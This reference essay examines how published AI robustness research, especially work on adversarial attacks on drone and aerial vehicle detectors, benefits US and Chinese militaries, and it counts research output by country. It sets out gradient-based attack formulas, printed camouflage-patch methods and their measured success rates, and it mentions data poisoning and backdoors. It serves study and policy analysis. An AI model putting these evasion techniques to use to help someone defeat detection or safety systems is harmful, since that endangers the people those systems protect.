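# Open AI safety and robustness research as unofficial sharing with rival militaries

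## What is military AI assurance knowledge, and how can publishing share it?

Assuring a military AI system means producing justified confidence that it will behave as intended in the conditions of its use. The knowledge this requires ranges from ethical principles to test software. Civilian researchers produce much of it and publish their findings, so any government can read them, including one whose forces may someday face the system. Official sharing occurs when one government deliberately passes such knowledge to another. Open publication can have a similar effect without an agreement or a chosen recipient. The rivals of most interest are the United States and China.

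### A drone and its target recogniser

In September 2026 Ukraine announced a trial of modules that steer a drone onto a moving vehicle. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes the test (Brave1 is a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster). Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find and acquire a lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies had up to three attempts each and needed two hits. Six passed and were recommended for procurement.

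That is a coarse test. If a module hits with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it scores at least two hits in three with probability 3p² − 2p³. A module that hits half its targets on average (p = 0.5) therefore passes half the time, and one with p = 0.8 passes about nine times in ten. A coarse test can still be useful because the ministry wanted to buy good products quickly and there were many manufacturers to screen. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) gives the ministry's count of more than 200 Ukrainian companies making AI drones.

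The most important part of the module is the recogniser, the software that identifies objects in the camera's images. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said such a system compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match. It does not understand the situation as an operator would. Another expert UNN interviewed warned that an error during a long autonomous flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

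The owner still needs to know things that three flights cannot show, including whether the recogniser finds the vehicle at dusk, in snow or under a net, and how often it locks onto a bus. The owner also needs to know whether an enemy can paint a vehicle so that the software no longer detects it, whether the software works as well after last week's update as it did before, and whether the pilot knows when to leave the automatic mode off.

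### Assurance, testing and robustness

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Several of the team worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They ask developers to build an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim is true. For the drone, the claim might be that in daylight, on open roads, at ranges up to 500 metres, the module strikes the vehicle the pilot selected and nothing else. That case would not cover use at night. Confidence can also lapse because the model or its surroundings may change after delivery, so the framework makes any declaration of assurance depend on continued checks.

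Much of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, the organised measurement of a system's performance and limits before and during its use. Testers cannot try every possible input. Even for greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, the number of possible pictures is about 24,000 digits long. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists other obstacles: outputs that are hard to predict, opaque models, and a complicated dependence on the training data. The difficulty most relevant to an enemy is sensitivity to small changes in input.

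Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs change, whether by accident or because of an adversary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the altered input stays similar to the original by some measure of distance. The Pentagon's guidebook describes more physical examples, such as appliqués and camouflage that confuse a recognition system but not a human observer.

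A narrower notion, local robustness, has an exact statement. Let x be an image, f(x) the label that the model gives it, d a change to the image and ε (epsilon) a limit on the size of the change. The model is locally robust at x if

f(x + d) = f(x) for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for size, and a common measure of it is the largest change to any single pixel. An adversarial example within the limit is a d that makes the equation false for an image the model had labelled correctly.

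A toy model shows why a very small ε can matter. Suppose the software multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports "vehicle" when the total is above zero. If an image scores 150, shifting every pixel by 2 units on a 255-unit scale, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 200. The software no longer reports a vehicle, though a person would hardly notice the change. With ε = 1 the total can fall by at most 100, so the model is locally robust for that image at that limit.

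The formula guarantees less than its name suggests. It applies to one image at a time and does not require the original label to be right, so a model that consistently calls a bus a tank satisfies it. It also does not cover a net or a coat of mud, which changes many pixels by far more than any small ε. Failing to find a harmful d does not prove that none exists. Formal verification can prove this in some cases, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged these methods inadequate for open-ended safety-critical situations and for complex autonomous agents that interact with people.

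### Five kinds of assurance knowledge

Some of what the drone's owner needs can be written down, and some of it consists of a test team's habits. This reference sorts that knowledge into unofficial categories of its own: principles, methods, tools, test data and results, and working practice.

Principles set out the standards a system should meet for its users and everyone else. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, repeats the Pentagon's five principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" covers the ability to disengage a system that shows unintended behaviour. For the drone, this means that somebody must be able to call off the attack, or the module must break off by itself when the picture stops making sense. A rival gains little from reading this, since it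 does not explain how to build the cut-off or how to tell whether it works.

Methods are the procedures for finding out how a system performs. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly distinguish Pentagon instructions and manuals, which set out what is required, from guidebooks, which go into detail. One elementary method is to choose the right score. For example, a recogniser might check 1,000 images, 50 of which contain an armoured vehicle, and mark 60 of them, 45 correctly. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 98%. Its recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 45 out of 60, or 75%. A commander who saw only the accuracy figure would not know that one mark in four is wrong. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous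 Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers more elaborate techniques, including adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a simpler, safer function when the main one exceeds its limits.

Tools are methods in the form of software. For example, a program can add fog, blur and sensor noise to thousands of images and count the recogniser's mistakes. A test team that has this program doesn't need to write its own, but someone still has to decide which kinds of fog matter.

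Test data and results are more specific. For the drone, they would include footage of real vehicles through its own camera and a table of hits and misses by range, weather and target. The Pentagon publishes its testing method but not the data or results. Under its manual, testers assemble an independent test dataset that shares no items with the development data, and they withhold it even from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to it. The results would be more useful to an enemy than the test data because they would show the conditions in which the drone fails. In Ukraine's announcement, the ministry similarly gave the pass mark and the number of passes, but no company's hit rate.

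Working practice is how people apply other assurance knowledge, including how a tester chooses which anomaly to investigate and how a team decides when to refuse to sign off. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that official guidance explicitly covers AI assurance, but each program still has to turn its assurance needs into a test plan that people can carry out. The best practices in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) aim to bring testers without AI expertise to "an ~80-90% solution". That figure is a target, not a measurement, but it suggests how much is left to experience. Some of that experience is tacit and passes mainly between people who work together.

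### How the knowledge becomes public

Papers and conferences mainly spread methods. Between 2021 and July 2024, NIST counted more than 11,354 references on machine learning attacks and defences on a single preprint server. Militaries also contribute to this literature. Kapusta and colleagues wrote a paper for Pentagon programs, and the Pentagon's security reviewers cleared it for open publication in March 2025.

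Publishing can share tools in the form of software and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Test software is just as easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues point to *Inspect*, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and *Project Moonshot*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, as evaluation frameworks that governments could probably share without exposing sensitive information about national infrastructure.

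Civil certification guidance is a less obvious route. An aviation regulator has to tell manufacturers what evidence it will accept for a machine-learning component, and it does so publicly, so an air force can read the same guidance. The guidance may be less useful for military systems, however. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes these as more complex and consequential than commercial ones.

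Standards bodies write accepted practice into agreed standards. The Pentagon framework of Kapusta and colleagues relies heavily on these standards, including international ones for machinery safety and for risk management in medical devices. None of them was originally written for weapons, and Chinese engineers can read them too. Bucknall and colleagues consider writing standards one of the safer areas for cooperation between rivals, because standards mostly record what all sides already know. This also limits what a rival can learn from them.

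Armed forces also publish some of their own manuals, including both Pentagon guidebooks and the manual on operational testing.

### Available, obtained, used

Knowledge that the Pentagon publishes may be available to China without China having obtained or used it. Knowledge is available when a rival could get it without special permission. The rival obtains it when somebody on its side has a copy, and uses it when the copy changes something, such as a test plan, a training set or a decision not to field a weapon.

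The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook illustrates the gap between a document being available in China and the Chinese military using it. The Chinese report-sharing site Fxbaogao lists the guidebook under a Chinese title, with the date 27 February 2025. The listing is good evidence that the guidebook reached a Chinese website within weeks, but no evidence that anyone in the People's Liberation Army opened it, let alone that a Chinese test range works differently as a result. A citation in a military engineer's paper would be stronger evidence of acquisition. Establishing use would require a Chinese test procedure with recognisable borrowings, and even then both sides might have drawn on the same civilian source.

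Rivals also capture technology that nobody chose to share. VTC News, in *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, described two Russian technical intelligence reports on a damaged Bumblebee, a semi-autonomous Ukrainian drone that Russian forces had recovered at the front. The analysts could examine its circuit boards and chips. A captured drone does not normally come with its test records, so capture and publication tend to yield different kinds of knowledge.

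### Why a rival's reliability cuts both ways

A state might want its rival's weapons to be reliable because some failures can harm everyone. If a target-recognition system mistakes an airliner for a bomber, or fires on a patrol during a tense week, the other side may think the attack was ordered. Bucknall and colleagues cite the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon; by their account, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. But reliability also makes a drone more effective. Kapusta and colleagues blame slow military adoption of AI partly on uncertainty about testing and assurance, so removing that uncertainty may help a rival put more weapons into service sooner. A state would like to fix only those of its rival's errors that threaten bystanders or start wars, not those that merely cause misses, but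 better training data is unlikely to fix only the first kind.

The same difficulty applies to single findings. Suppose researchers report that a certain pattern on a vehicle's roof makes a common type of recogniser overlook it. One military could respond by adding the pattern to its training images or fitting a second sensor, while another could paint the pattern on its trucks. Nothing in the paper determines how a military will use it. A serious defender also needs to know the attack in order to test against it. The Pentagon's manual requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include evasion and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from.

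In the formula, the defending reader must guard against every d up to the limit, while the attacking reader needs only one that works. NIST also warns that many known defences are based on experience rather than proof and may fail against new attacks. However, the defender has its own recogniser and can test it as often as it likes, while the attacker usually has to guess which recogniser the enemy's drone uses. If the defender built it on an open-weight model, the attacker can practise on something close to the original.

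## What do published attacks on machine vision give a rival military?

Papers on attacking image recognition describe how to compute a pattern that makes software overlook a vehicle, and report how often such patterns have worked. Most of the trials used toy cars, car parks or digitally altered satellite pictures. A military that wanted to hide real trucks could start from these papers, but it would still have a good deal to work out for itself.

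### How an attack finds its pattern

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to increase the loss. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a paper on defending aerial detectors, state the attacker's problem in a form equivalent to

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over every d in Δ.

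Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and Δ (delta) is the set of changes the attacker can make. If the attacker may alter every pixel slightly, Δ contains all changes with ‖d‖ ≤ ε. For a sticker on a car roof, Δ contains changes of any strength inside one small area.

The quickest way to find a harmful change takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L),

where ∇L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, gives the direction in which each pixel must move to raise the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, credit this method to Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors. It is the attack that took 200 off the toy recogniser's score earlier. One step is the best possible attack on that model because the gradient never changes direction.

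In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step can overshoot. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel value x and equals 10 − (x − 3)². The attacker starts at x = 0, where the loss is 1, and may move up to 5 units. The one-step attack jumps to x = 5 and reaches a loss of 6. An attacker who moves one unit at a time and recomputes the gradient stops at x = 3, where the loss is 10. The iterated attack repeats

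x(k+1) = clip[x(k) + α · sign(∇L)],

with a small step α (alpha). "Clip" pulls the image back whenever it strays more than ε from the original.

Both versions assume that the attacker can edit the image itself. Somebody hiding a truck can't edit the pictures in an enemy's camera, but can print a pattern and lay it on the roof. The pattern has to survive changes of angle, size and light, so researchers optimise it over many simulated views:

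minimise, over patterns P, the average of s(t(x, P)) over random views t,

where s is the detector's confidence that a vehicle is present. They usually add penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels.

All of these calculations need a model to attack, but an attacker who lacks the enemy's model can compute the pattern on a substitute and hope that it also works on the enemy's. Suppose the enemy also uses a toy recogniser with weights of ±0.01, and its weights have the same sign as the substitute's for 75% of the 10,000 pixels. The attacker's shift lowers the enemy's score at 7,500 pixels and raises it at 2,500, for a net fall of 100 instead of 200. An image that scored 150 now scores 50 and still counts as a vehicle. With 90% agreement, the score falls by 160 and the attack succeeds.

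### Training against attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over d in Δ of L(f(x + d; θ), y) ],

where θ (theta) stands for the model's weights. The inner part finds the most harmful change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model gets even that image right. A defender therefore has to be able to attack its own model. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, call effective attacks a crucial part of defence for this reason.

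The method protects only against the changes in Δ, so training a model against faint changes to every pixel does not prepare it for a garish poster on a roof. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training in pixel space can also lower accuracy on ordinary images by up to 20%. The training becomes unstable when data are scarce, as they would be for an air force with a few hundred labelled pictures of a new area.

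Their own defence, ARMOR, avoids the inner maximisation. They blacken the backgrounds of fewer than 1,000 labelled training images and put patches of random pixels on the vehicles. They report confidence above 0.90 on unattacked cars and, under attack, confidence that was in the best case 0.32 higher than with the best existing defences. The tests included an attacker who knew the defence, and also printed patches, which many defence papers omit.

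### What the experiments found

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) reports an early military experiment by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, with the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. The team digitally pasted patches onto aircraft in overhead images and ran YOLOv2, a public object detector, on the images. They measured its average precision, which combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds. A patch covering about 1% of the box around each aircraft cut this score to 37.8%, while random noise of the same size left it at 94.0%. Patches placed beside the aircraft had much less effect, with a score of 83.3% compared with 99.0% for noise. One pattern worked on different types of aircraft, but the team did not print it.

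Du and colleagues, from two Australian universities, did print their patches. They put them on or around three real cars and filmed the cars from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. Roof patches cut the detector's average confidence by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the light and the site. For the white car, standing still in sunlight, confidence fell by 71% in the street but only 25% in the car park.

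The attackers in this trial had complete knowledge of the detector and prepared each patch using several hundred photographs of the same place. The trial also had no printed control patch. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, so part of the outdoor effect may have come simply from covering the roof.

Digital tests also gave the wrong ranking of designs, with strips on the ground around the car beating the roof patch, which worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Their own digital tests produced the same ranking as the Australian team's, but their outdoor figures come from that team, so the two papers contain only one field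 trial.

Chinese researchers have worked on painting the whole vehicle. The *Dual Attention Suppression* (DAS) team at Beihang University assumed that different models rely on similar parts of an object, and computed a pattern that draws the models' attention away from those parts. They stuck it on a toy car, took 144 photographs and tested them on four detectors they had not used to design the pattern. Later that year, *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 144 new photographs and its own pattern, which covered almost the entire body. Most of the *FCA* team worked at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which each detector correctly located the car.

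| Detector | Beihang test: plain car | Beihang test: DAS | Academy test: plain car | Academy test: DAS | Academy test: FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| SSD | 90 | 56 | 78 | 52 | 29 |
| Faster R-CNN | 68 | 44 | 89 | 65 | 24 |
| Mask R-CNN | 94 | 55 | 97 | 68 | 29 |

The Beihang result mostly held up when others tested it. The pattern again lowered three of the four scores by more than 20 points, but it had no effect on YOLO-v5. The academy's pattern did better, though YOLO-v5 still found the car in about two-thirds of the photographs. The team had computed that pattern on an older YOLO model, so a shared family name is evidently a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer.

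Newer papers try to overcome these weaknesses. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) optimises vehicle camouflage against several models at once so that it will also fool other models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) blends the vehicle into its surroundings and reports success against unfamiliar detectors and in physical tests, though one of its two techniques works less well in ground-level pictures. *VFACamou* (2026) designs clothing to hide people from drones, but still describes physical camouflage as highly challenging under drone reconnaissance because the target's geometry and lighting keep changing.

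### What Chinese military writers say about countering AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats an enemy's AI as a target. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, a Defense One article, summarise a concept set out in *PLA Daily* in May 2025 that calls for simultaneous attacks on the enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include planting false examples and changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs, and attacks on computing power range from striking data centres to flooding the spectrum with noise. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the American research organisation CNA, finds that Chinese writers base their own plans for AI-enabled war on the same three elements.

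Some of this vocabulary matches the open research. Singer and Graham cite a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists adversarial attacks, data pollution and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). The list suggests that the researchers knew the field, but it is not evidence that any unit has painted a truck with a computed pattern.

The most concrete case in the article owes little to machine-learning papers. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. This fooled the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and its guns revealed their positions by firing. That side lost more than half of its fire units. Armies used decoys long before neural networks existed, and decoys work by creating false targets, whereas adversarial patches usually make a detector miss something that is there.

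Chinese experts also worry about weaknesses in their own military's AI, so a published attack serves as a warning to them. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics, who were optimistic about AI for finding and striking targets but feared that relying on it would leave systems open to adversarial examples. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* adds that Chinese experts appear to doubt the robustness of the PLA's military standards and testing practices.

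American officers can learn both lessons too. A 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article urges the Navy to learn to hide from algorithms and explains physical adversarial attacks as a way to do it.

### From a paper to a hidden truck

An army that wanted to use this research would first have to guess which model the enemy runs. A RAND study of attacks on Pentagon AI describes digital attacks with full knowledge of the model as the attacker's best case. Evidence is mixed on whether attacks developed on one model work on another. Adhikari and colleagues cite a finding that patches trained on YOLO also fool Faster R-CNN, while Du and colleagues cite work in which attacks computed on YOLOv2 transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. A military can test its pattern on many public models, but it will rarely learn whether the pattern fooled the enemy's model.

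Photographs of the scene are easier to get. An army hiding trucks on its own ground can fly its own drone over them.

Range is a harder problem. Du and colleagues present their results as a threat to the analysis of satellite images, but they filmed from 40 and 60 metres. Their roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. At 30 centimetres per pixel, it would be about four pixels by three in a satellite image, too few to carry the detail of a pattern designed at 200 by 160 pixels. A bigger patch would help, but the truck's roof limits its size. Distance doesn't always favour the detector, though. In the academy's simulations, FCA succeeded least often at middle distances and more often again at the longest one.

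In simulated snow, rain and fog, the Australian team's street roof patch cut scores by 62% instead of 71%. Patches prepared with simulated weather were even less effective. Weather also reduced the average precision of Woo and Lee's detector by about two-fifths on cars without patches, so the truck may evade detection in heavy fog without one.

These experiments all used ordinary cameras. A thermal camera registers heat and a radar registers reflected radio waves, so a pattern optimised for its colours isn't designed to affect either. Military camouflage makers do work on thermal and radar signatures. Singer and Graham mention a Chinese company that markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors together, and the PLA's concept includes coatings and emitters that make one vehicle resemble another. The vision papers don't explain how to alter these signatures, so an army would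 have to learn that from its own signature measurements or its suppliers.

It is also harder to hide from a circling drone than in a single photograph. Faster R-CNN still detected the fully painted toy car in 24% of pictures. If a drone took six looks, each with an independent 24% chance of detecting the car, it would detect it at least once about 81% of the time (1 − 0.76⁶). The true figure would probably be lower, because successive views of the same car are similar. A drone that acts on a single sighting will also act on more false alarms.

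Finally, a printed patch may stop working when the enemy retrains its model. The patch then has to be replaced, but the troops using it may not know that it has failed. If the enemy captures a patch, it can add photographs of it to its training data. Whether the enemy can field a retrained model depends on how quickly it can collect labelled images, test the new version and send it to its units.

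### Who gains from publication?

One view is that publishing an attack arms anyone who wants to use it. The two Chinese camouflage papers are good evidence for this view. The academy's team used the Beihang group's images, an open driving simulator and public detectors, and within about six months it had a stronger attack than the one it started from. A military institution had therefore obtained civilian research and used it, at least in a laboratory. The team then offered its own code publicly.

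The opposite view is that publication lets every defender find the flaw before an enemy exploits it. Du and colleagues released their code and data to encourage research on robustness, and Wang and colleagues used Du's attack in 2026 to test ARMOR. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes how researchers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, publicly demonstrated ways to fool a Tesla, so the carmaker could read about the weakness at the same time as anyone who wanted to abuse it.

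The second view seems stronger for the general discovery that detectors have this flaw. Anyone with a model can compute its gradient, so a competent military laboratory could find the attack without help, and secrecy would mostly hide the flaw from owners who had not thought to look for it. But a finished pattern that works against a popular open model saves the attacker work immediately, while every owner of a system built on that model has to retrain, retest and redeploy. Du and colleagues published their attack five years before ARMOR appeared. Other defences came sooner, but a military that updates its drones every few years would have been exposed for much of that time, even if its engineers had read the paper the week it came out.

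## How much of this research do Chinese military-affiliated authors write?

One of the two Chinese camouflage papers came from an institution of the Chinese armed forces, and the other came from a university with close defence ties. There appears to be no public count of other AI assurance papers from either kind of institution. The available counts cover Chinese research as a whole, or papers that Americans write with Chinese defence institutions in all fields of science. Neither gives a military share, and any share would depend heavily on how "military-affiliated" is defined.

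### Output by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project that tracks scientific publishing, counts 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Articles with authors in both countries count toward both totals. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%.

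These growth rates suggest that the yearly gap was much smaller by 2024 than the totals imply. At steady growth rates, China's output would have risen from about 460 articles in 2019 to 2,100 in 2024, and the United States' from about 1,500 to 2,500, though actual growth was probably less steady.

The American articles averaged 48.1 citations and the Chinese ones 35.5, but more of the Chinese articles are recent and have had less time to be cited. It is fairer to compare the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, which includes 1,643 American articles (13.9% of the American total) and 916 Chinese ones (13.5% of the Chinese total). Tsinghua University has more articles in this group than any other organisation (145, against 126 for Carnegie Mellon).

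The observatory defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, adversarial inputs, and testing and evaluation, which a military would want. It also includes explainability, alignment with human values and undesired bias, so a paper on unfair loan decisions counts as much as one on camouflage. The observatory normally excludes work that only makes a model more accurate.

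A trained classifier applies this definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of its database reports that staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and that other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. Measured against human labels, the classifier's precision on safety research was 73.1% and its recall was 79.8%. Its false hits and misses therefore nearly cancel out, and the true total would be about 92% (0.731 ÷ 0.798) of the classifier's count. For China that would be about 6,200 articles instead of 6,772, if the classifier makes errors at the same rate on Chinese papers as on others.

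A larger gap is that these tables include only articles with an English title or abstract. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the tables attributes this limit to Chinese policies that have made Chinese-language publication data hard to get. The tables also omit unpublished military research.

### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

The Emerging Technology Observatory has published three editions of its figures on AI safety research, and the American share fell by almost half between the first and the third. The first two rows below come from its *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. In those rows, each country's article count is its share multiplied by the total. In the last row, the total is calculated from the published counts and shares.

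| Years covered | All articles | US share | Chinese share | US articles | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | about 12,000 | about 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | about 13,500 | about 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 6,772 |

Arithmetically, the American share fell because the total nearly doubled between the first and third editions, while the American count was about the same in both. But the American count should have risen, because the third edition replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output was growing. Instead, the third edition has about 1,700 fewer American articles than the second.

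The most likely explanation is a change in the data. According to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the Emerging Technology Observatory rebuilt its records of where authors work, which lowered some countries' counts. It also dropped a commercial source that had supplied about 7% of publications, but found that this had little effect on overall figures. The observatory doesn't say how much either change affected the safety figures.

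Articles with no recorded country also lower every country's share, because they are included in the total but not assigned to any country. In the current table, the ten leading countries' shares add up to only 57%. Other countries account for some of the remainder, but if 30% of all articles had no recorded country, the American share would rise from 21% of all articles to 30% of those with a recorded country.

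The ratio of Chinese to American articles does not depend on the changing total. For every 100 American articles, there were about 30 Chinese ones in the first edition, 40 in the second and 57 in the third. The corrected affiliations may also explain part of that rise, but Chinese output also grew faster than American output within the latest edition.

### Adversarial machine learning

However, China publishes more than the United States on attacks on models and defences against them. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning* counts 8,984 English-language articles from China for 2019–2024, or 27% of the total, and 6,064 from the United States, or 18%. Chinese output roughly doubled, while American output fell by 9%. China also slightly leads in research on autonomy, with 19% of articles against 18%, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates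 to the Research Almanac*.

The adversarial figure calls for caution because it exceeds the Chinese total for all AI safety by 2,212 articles, even though the safety definition includes adversarial inputs. At least that many adversarial articles must fall outside the safety count. The observatory uses different models to sort different subjects, which could explain the mismatch. The larger count may also include papers that have little to do with attacks, since the word "adversarial" occurs in "generative adversarial network", a technique for producing images.

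The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, counts only the most-cited 10% of papers and finds countries more evenly matched. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies top 10 country snapshot* (2023) ranked Australia, Britain and the United States, combined, first in the world in "adversarial AI and reverse engineering". A year later, Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* reported that the three were "on par with China". China therefore seems to publish the most in this field, but its lead in influential papers is less certain.

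None of these figures separates military-affiliated authors from civilian ones. The observatory's database sorts organisations into education, company, non-profit, government and unknown, so a military university would probably appear under education. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024) maps co-authorship in research on military uses of machine learning, and finds that Chinese authors worked with American, Australian and English ones in 2017 and 2018. It groups authors by country rather than by military affiliation.

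### Who counts as military-affiliated?

The narrowest definition of "military-affiliated" includes only bodies that belong to the armed forces, such as the Academy of Military Science or the National University of Defense Technology, which reports directly to China's Central Military Commission. A slightly wider definition adds state-owned companies that make weapons and laboratories that the government designates for defence research, many of which are in civilian universities.

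The next group of institutions is much larger. It includes the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities with close ties to the PLA, among them Beihang, where the first camouflage team worked. It also includes universities that a civilian defence agency, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), runs jointly with other authorities. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026), a study from the Center for Research Security & Integrity, an American non-profit, counts at least 58 of these jointly run universities.

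The widest definitions rest on military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of combining civilian and defence research. Stoff and colleagues note that, taken to its logical conclusion, the policy would make any Chinese institution doing science or engineering a possible supporter of the military, though in practice institutions vary widely in what they can do for defence and what they are supposed to do. But they argue that American partners should assume an officially designated laboratory looks for military applications in everything it studies, including environmental science.

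That is a good reason to treat the designated laboratories as a separate category, but a weaker reason to count every engineer at a university like Beihang as military-affiliated, since its vision researchers may have no contact with a weapons programme. But leaving Beihang out would hide a real channel to the military, because the Academy of Military Science took up Beihang's camouflage work within months.

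### Papers written with American partners

Stoff and colleagues used the narrower standard. They collected the English and Chinese names of more than 200 laboratories known or suspected to do defence work, then searched Dimensions, a publication database, for papers with at least one author at one of these laboratories and one in the United States. They excluded papers with more than 15 authors, assuming that most people on such a paper have little contact with each other. After checking each laboratory's official status, they were left with 45 laboratories and 1,793 papers from January 2019 to July 2025. Of these papers, 313 acknowledged funding from one of four US federal agencies.

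For earlier congressional testimony, Stoff counted American papers with a co-author at any Chinese institution that was affiliated with the military or supported defence research. He found about 27,000 over nearly the same period, fifteen times as many as in the later count, mostly because the earlier definition was broader.

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025, the House Select Committee on China identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. More than 700 involved China's "defense research and industrial base", which the committee defines to include PLA bodies, designated laboratories, arms companies, the security services, the Seven Sons and every university that SASTIND co-administers. In *Containment Breach*, a parallel investigation of the Energy Department, the committee found about 4,350 papers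 with Chinese partners over the same two years.

| Source | Chinese partners | American papers searched | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoff's testimony | Any military or defence-supporting institution | All | Jan 2019–Jan 2025 | about 27,000 |
| Stoff and colleagues | 45 designated defence laboratories | All | Jan 2019–July 2025 | 1,793 |
| Stoff and colleagues | 45 designated defence laboratories | Crediting federal funds | Jan 2019–July 2025 | 313 |
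| House Select Committee on China | Defence research and industrial base | Crediting the Pentagon | June 2023–June 2025 | over 700 |
| House Select Committee on China | Defence research and industrial base | Crediting the Energy Department | June 2023–June 2025 | about 2,200 |

The committee has given other numbers for its Pentagon investigation. Its press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money Used to Fund* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), puts the number of defence-linked papers at about 800. In July 2026, the committee's chairman said the report had identified about 2,400 papers, rather than 1,400, and did not explain the increase (Moolenaar, 2026, *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*). The report's own figures are safer to use because it describes how the committee arrived at them. Arab News reported that the Chinese embassy called the report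 "groundless".

The second set of counts also adds little confirmation, because the two sets are not fully independent. The committee used the same database as Stoff and Eads and thanks them for data and software. Both groups also want Congress to restrict such collaborations. The counts may still be right, and anyone with access to the database can repeat the searches.

Very little of this research concerns AI assurance. Four laboratories account for almost 37% of the 1,793 papers, and they specialise in powder metallurgy, the solidification of metals, welding and computational physics. Many of the metallurgy papers come from one long-running partnership at the University of Tennessee.

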